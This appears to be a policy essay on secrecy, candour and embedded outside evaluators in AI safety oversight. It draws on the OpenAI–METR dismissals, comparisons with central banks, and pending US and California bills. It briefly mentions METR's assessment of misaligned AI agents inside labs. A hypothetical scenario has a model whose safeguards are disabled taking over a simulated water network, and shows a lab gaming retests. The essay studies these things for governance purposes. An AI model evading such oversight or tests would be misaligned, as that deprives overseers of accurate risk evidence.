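OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

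Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. It urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

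Both accounts could be partly true. An employee could break a rule about sensitive information while trying to help an evaluator, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people whose warnings it disliked. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. None of that is public. METR's praise for OpenAI's openness doesn't show which account is right, because a company can be open with an investigator and still punish an employee for what he told the investigator.

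The dispute is therefore some evidence that employees who deal with outside evaluators take a risk when the limits are unclear, but poor evidence that OpenAI punishes candour. Someone at OpenAI who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest response is to tell evaluators less. Staff could respond this way even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. But the claim that they already have comes from the three researchers, and nobody has published a measure of how freely staff spoke before and after October.

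OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules. A lab that could not stop employees from passing on trade secrets or attack methods would probably give fewer outsiders access. OpenAI could protect that interest and still reduce the uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

Anthropic relies on its employees in a similar way. Its February policy gave most staff the complete Risk Reports, partly so that they could object if the public version left out something important. In July the company narrowed this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the others, because some of the information had become too sensitive to circulate widely. The change may well improve security, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission, and the company could more easily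 work out who had complained. The policy allows anonymous reports and promises to protect those who make them from retaliation.

OpenAI's oversight groups could still examine the dismissals without publishing secrets. They could read the messages in confidence and announce only whether the researchers had broken a clear rule and whether the company had applied it equally to others. Employees would then know better what they could safely tell an evaluator, if they trusted the people who read the messages.

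## What the cases share and what carries over to AI

If OpenAI's oversight groups read the files in confidence and announced only a verdict, they would be partly open and partly closed. Most evidence about such arrangements comes from bodies quite unlike an AI safety committee. In the table, M marks something researchers measured, D something that documents or events show, and A something people assert without evidence outsiders can check. A dash means the case offers no evidence.

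| Case | What was secret, from whom, for how long | Who could check | Candour | Binding force | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Transcripts, from the public, for five years (D) | Anyone, after five years (D) | Fewer questions and more figures once members expected readers (M) | The vote sets the rate (D) | No scheming in the old transcripts, by a Reserve Bank's account (D) |
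| Bank of England | First session, from the public, for good; later sessions for eight years (D) | Anyone, for votes and signed reasons (D) | A private first session protects open inquiry (A) | The vote sets the rate (D) | – |
| European Central Bank | Names and votes, from the public and governments, for 30 years (D) | Hardly anyone outside (D) | Anonymity lets governors speak freely (A) | The decision sets the rate (D) | Governments would put pressure on named governors (A) |
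| Basel Committee | Discussions and papers, from the public, with no release date (D) | Members' own inspectors, who publish grades (D) | Officials speak more honestly (A) | The United States had not applied the 2017 deal nine years later (D) | Large banks won the use of their own models (D) by capturing the Committee (A) |
| Britain's AISI | Terms of access and many results, from the public, with no release date (D) | The tested lab and officials (D) | Labs supply models with safeguards off (D) | Anthropic withheld a model without penalty (D) | Dependence on labs softens what it publishes (A) |
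| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings and the full agreement, from non-members, with no release date (D) | Other members, in part (A) | Members share awkward findings (A) | Sharing is voluntary (D) | Action against copying protects members' sales (A) |
| Planned standards authority | Talks and drafts, from all but three labs, with no release date (A) | Nobody outside (A) | – | No statute or supervisor (A) | A rival calls it a cartel (A) |
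| Labs' public promises | Internal evidence, from the public, with no release date (D) | Reviewers the lab admits (D) | Strict promises discouraged labs from admitting danger (A) | Average score of 53% on White House promises (M); Anthropic dropped its promise to pause (D) | Labs set their own limits (D) |

Only one of the candour entries is based on measurement, and it comes from a central bank. The Swedish study would add a second, also from a central bank. AISI's entry is documented, but it concerns access to models, and a lab can give access to a model without sharing its doubts about it. The bodies that deal with AI therefore defend their secrecy mainly by claiming that it encourages candour, which nobody has tested in those bodies.

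The table probably understates how useful confidential bodies are. Broken promises make the news, but the public may never hear about it if a private warning through the Forum stops an attack.

### People who work for the firms they restrain

Members of an interest-rate committee are public officials who set one number, and they do not work for banks. A lab's representative on an AI body works for one of the firms the body is meant to restrain, and may fear her managers more than the public. The Fed evidence therefore probably overstates how much more candidly members of an AI body would speak if the public were excluded. It can't show what would happen if the body also kept what she said from her managers.

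An interest-rate committee sets one number, so its members have little to trade. An AI safety committee has to decide which tests to run, what score is too high, which safeguards count and how long a delay should last, so one lab can accept another's deadline in return for a looser threshold. Elster expected more of this bargaining in private, so a closed AI committee may strike more deals than a closed interest-rate committee would.

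The Basel Committee resembles an AI body more closely, because it depends on data from the firms it restrains. But its members are supervisors and central banks, which can turn an agreement into national rules, usually after a public consultation. A forum of firms cannot make such rules, so five labs that agree to a delay can only promise it to one another, and another company might sue them for restricting competition. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some useful forms of coordination between labs are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A deal between labs also skips the public consultation, where outsiders can object to a draft. Adding government bodies helps only if they have legal powers over the labs, and AISI has none.

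The findings that depend on ordinary incentives carry over best to AI. People who fear being judged will settle disputes before the official meeting, whatever the subject, and firms that see early drafts will shape them.

### How quickly AI records go out of date

If an AI committee released its transcripts after about five years, as the Fed does, the public would read in December 2026 what members had said in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Historians could still learn how members reasoned and whom they deferred to, but the transcripts would come out far too late to correct a rule about current models.

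Speed also makes it harder to know when to act. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is meant to produce evidence sooner. Labs design their own precautions but must disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can check the labs' claims.

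Prat's argument would allow a much shorter delay for AI than for interest rates, because a released model's faults often appear within months. But after a few months most of the speakers would still be in the same jobs. The Fed found a delay that works tolerably well both for keeping the record useful and for protecting speakers' careers. For AI, a delay short enough to be useful would be too short to protect careers, so a body has to protect its members in some other way or accept that they will speak guardedly.

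Some evidence also stays dangerous. An old discussion of interest rates can no longer move markets, but a method for making a pathogen more harmful may work for decades. Dangerous details can also be hard to separate from the reasons for a decision. A member who says she isn't worried because a particular step always fails has explained her vote and told an attacker which step to fix. Staff would have to edit a record of such discussions far more heavily than the Fed edits its transcripts, and they could remove embarrassing parts along with the dangerous ones.

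### Partial openness and its weaknesses

The easiest compromise, which comes from the APSA task force, is to publish decisions and reasons but not the discussion. Members can still hide their real reason, or give one so vague that readers learn almost nothing from it, such as that testing "raised questions that need more time". A body could limit this vagueness by naming the rule it applied and the result that triggered it.

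A body could publish an account of the discussion without names, or with names after a delay. Leaving out names, as under the Chatham House Rule, gives little protection when only a handful of labs are involved. Where anonymity does work, it also protects a member who got a threshold loosened to suit their employer.

Published dissents show readers that a decision was contested and why, as the Bank of England's signed paragraphs do. But the public would treat a signed dissent by a lab's employee as the lab's own position, so the lab's lawyers would want to approve it. Members may also dissent just to stand out, as in Levy's model.

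An outside reviewer can dissent more easily. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed, and thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk. But METR had no vote, so Anthropic could proceed despite the objection.

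Mandatory record-keeping lets a court, a legislature or a later inquiry find out what happened, without itself requiring publication. The rule has to cover working papers from the start; an American bank regulator risked losing its Basel papers because it did not count them as records. People who know their words will be kept on file may telephone instead of writing. A complete archive of discussions about dangerous models would attract thieves, and the body would have to pay to guard it.

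Overseers with full access can read everything in private and tell the public whether the published account is accurate. The public then depends on the overseers' judgement and independence, and on how much the lab lets the overseers publish.

### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei made overseers of this kind the first step of his September plan. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for other labs.

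Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive this access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

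*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's first results, published on 5 November, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

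In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That time, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. The difference in subject probably explains much of the contrast with the autumn, since how a lab uses AI to speed up its research is among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic said the autumn redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason.

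The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can't interpret evidence they can't see, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR did publish a disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing its access might have left that out. However, the review came out nearly four months after 15 July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime, so the warning came too late to be of much use to the public.

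The blogger SE Gyges had rejected the idea in September, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that some of them are too close to people at the labs, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR had itself disclosed the social ties and its use of a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's published objections show that it can criticise Anthropic, but not that it could stop a release.

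Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Proposals to make access compulsory

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), partly answers the complaint about authority. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. If a law required embedded evaluators, a lab could no longer end the arrangement after a bad report. It might still choose which evaluators to admit, unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

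California released its own recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, officials could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap AI that improves itself. Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed two laws that would help, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of auditors, with standards for their independence. Another state bill, the Assure Act, would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

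The FRONTIER Act began in Congress as a bipartisan bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set duties that grew with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports, and replaced differing state rules with one national standard. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a section-by-section summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. By early December there were two rival bills, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them with the FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

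| Proposal | Who would check the labs | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Independent testers, against state standards | The state could order an emergency shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, updated | Independent verification organisations | A new federal regulator could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
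| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the labs | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors hired by a lab have reason to worry about whether it will hire them again. Government evaluators don't have that problem, but they answer to politicians, and in September the White House wanted to keep new models away from Britain's testers.

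Giving officials stronger powers also doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. Labs send incident reports to the state of California, but existing law exempts those reports from public-records requests. A legislature that wants overseers to inform the public has to decide what they may publish and who settles disputes over redactions.

### A sixty-day delay, from day 1 to the end of the year

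A hypothetical body has seven members: five labs, A to E, and two governments. Lab A plans to release a model in ten days. A government tester switches off the model's safeguards, and the model takes over a simulated water company's network in 6 of 20 attempts. The body's published rule requires a 60-day delay if the model succeeds more than five times, unless a majority finds that the safeguards make up for the danger. Lab A may speak but not vote.

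The two governments and Labs B and C vote for the delay, and Labs D and E vote against it. B and C may be worried about water companies, but they also sell competing products. D and E may trust the safeguards, or they may expect their own next models to score just as badly.

Suppose the body uses all five designs. It publishes its decision, reasons and dissents immediately, an account of the discussion without speakers' names after 30 days, and a version with names after a year. It records everything, and an overseer has full access.

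| Who | Day 1 | Day 30 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The model's name, its score, the rule, the delay, the 4–2 count and the dissenters' reasons | The arguments without names, and the overseer's first report | Who argued and voted for what, but not the method of attack |
| Lab A | Each member's vote and how the attack worked, but not the full test | Whether its repairs pass a retest | How the body treated later models with similar scores |
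| Labs B to E | Each vote, and enough about the attack to check their own models | Whether Lab A's repairs work | The same as Lab A |
| The two governments | Everything, including the full test | The retest in detail | Whether the repaired model caused harm |
| The overseer | Everything, including members' calls before the vote | What Lab A has done with the model since | Whether the named account matches the recording |

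The pressure starts before day 1. Lab A can call a minister, and D and E can agree on their votes in advance. The overseer will learn of these calls only if members have to log them.

Lab A can also argue, with some justification, that the score was bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent, which is below the limit, will still exceed five successes in about one test out of five. But Lab A could exploit the same randomness. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent passes a single test 42 percent of the time. If Lab A may take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to 80 percent. The body therefore has to fix the number of retests, and how to combine their results, before anyone sees a score.

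On day 1 the public learns that two members dissented but not which two. Reporters will guess that they were labs, and Lab A knows they were. D and E may therefore have voted partly to earn a favour for their own next release. Lab A may accuse B and C of voting to hold back a competitor. If Lab A sues, the published rule and score will help the body show that it treated Lab A fairly.

During the delay, Lab A could give the model to fifty selected customers and call it a trial, or use it internally to build its successor. Neither is a public release, so the rule has to define what Lab A must stop doing. An overseer inside the company could see whether Lab A had stopped, but outsiders would find out only through a leak.

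The account on day 30 may quote an unnamed member who said that its next model would probably fail too. Readers could guess that the member was D or E, because no other member is likely to have said that. A representative who foresaw this would have kept quiet, and the other members would have lost a useful warning. Lab A might also redact the overseer's report, but the overseer could still tell readers whether anything important was missing.

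After a year, Lab A will probably have replaced the model, and few customers will care who voted to delay it. The record is still useful for comparison. If Lab B's model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on day 200 and the body did not delay it, readers can look up what Lab B's representative said about Lab A and ask what had changed.

They will find it harder to tell whether the delay was right. Lab A repaired the model before releasing it, so nobody saw what the original would have done in public. The overseer could have kept a copy of the original and tested it a year later, with the safeguards Lab A had first proposed, against the attacks known by then. If none of those attacks got through, D and E would have a good case that the delay had been unnecessary.
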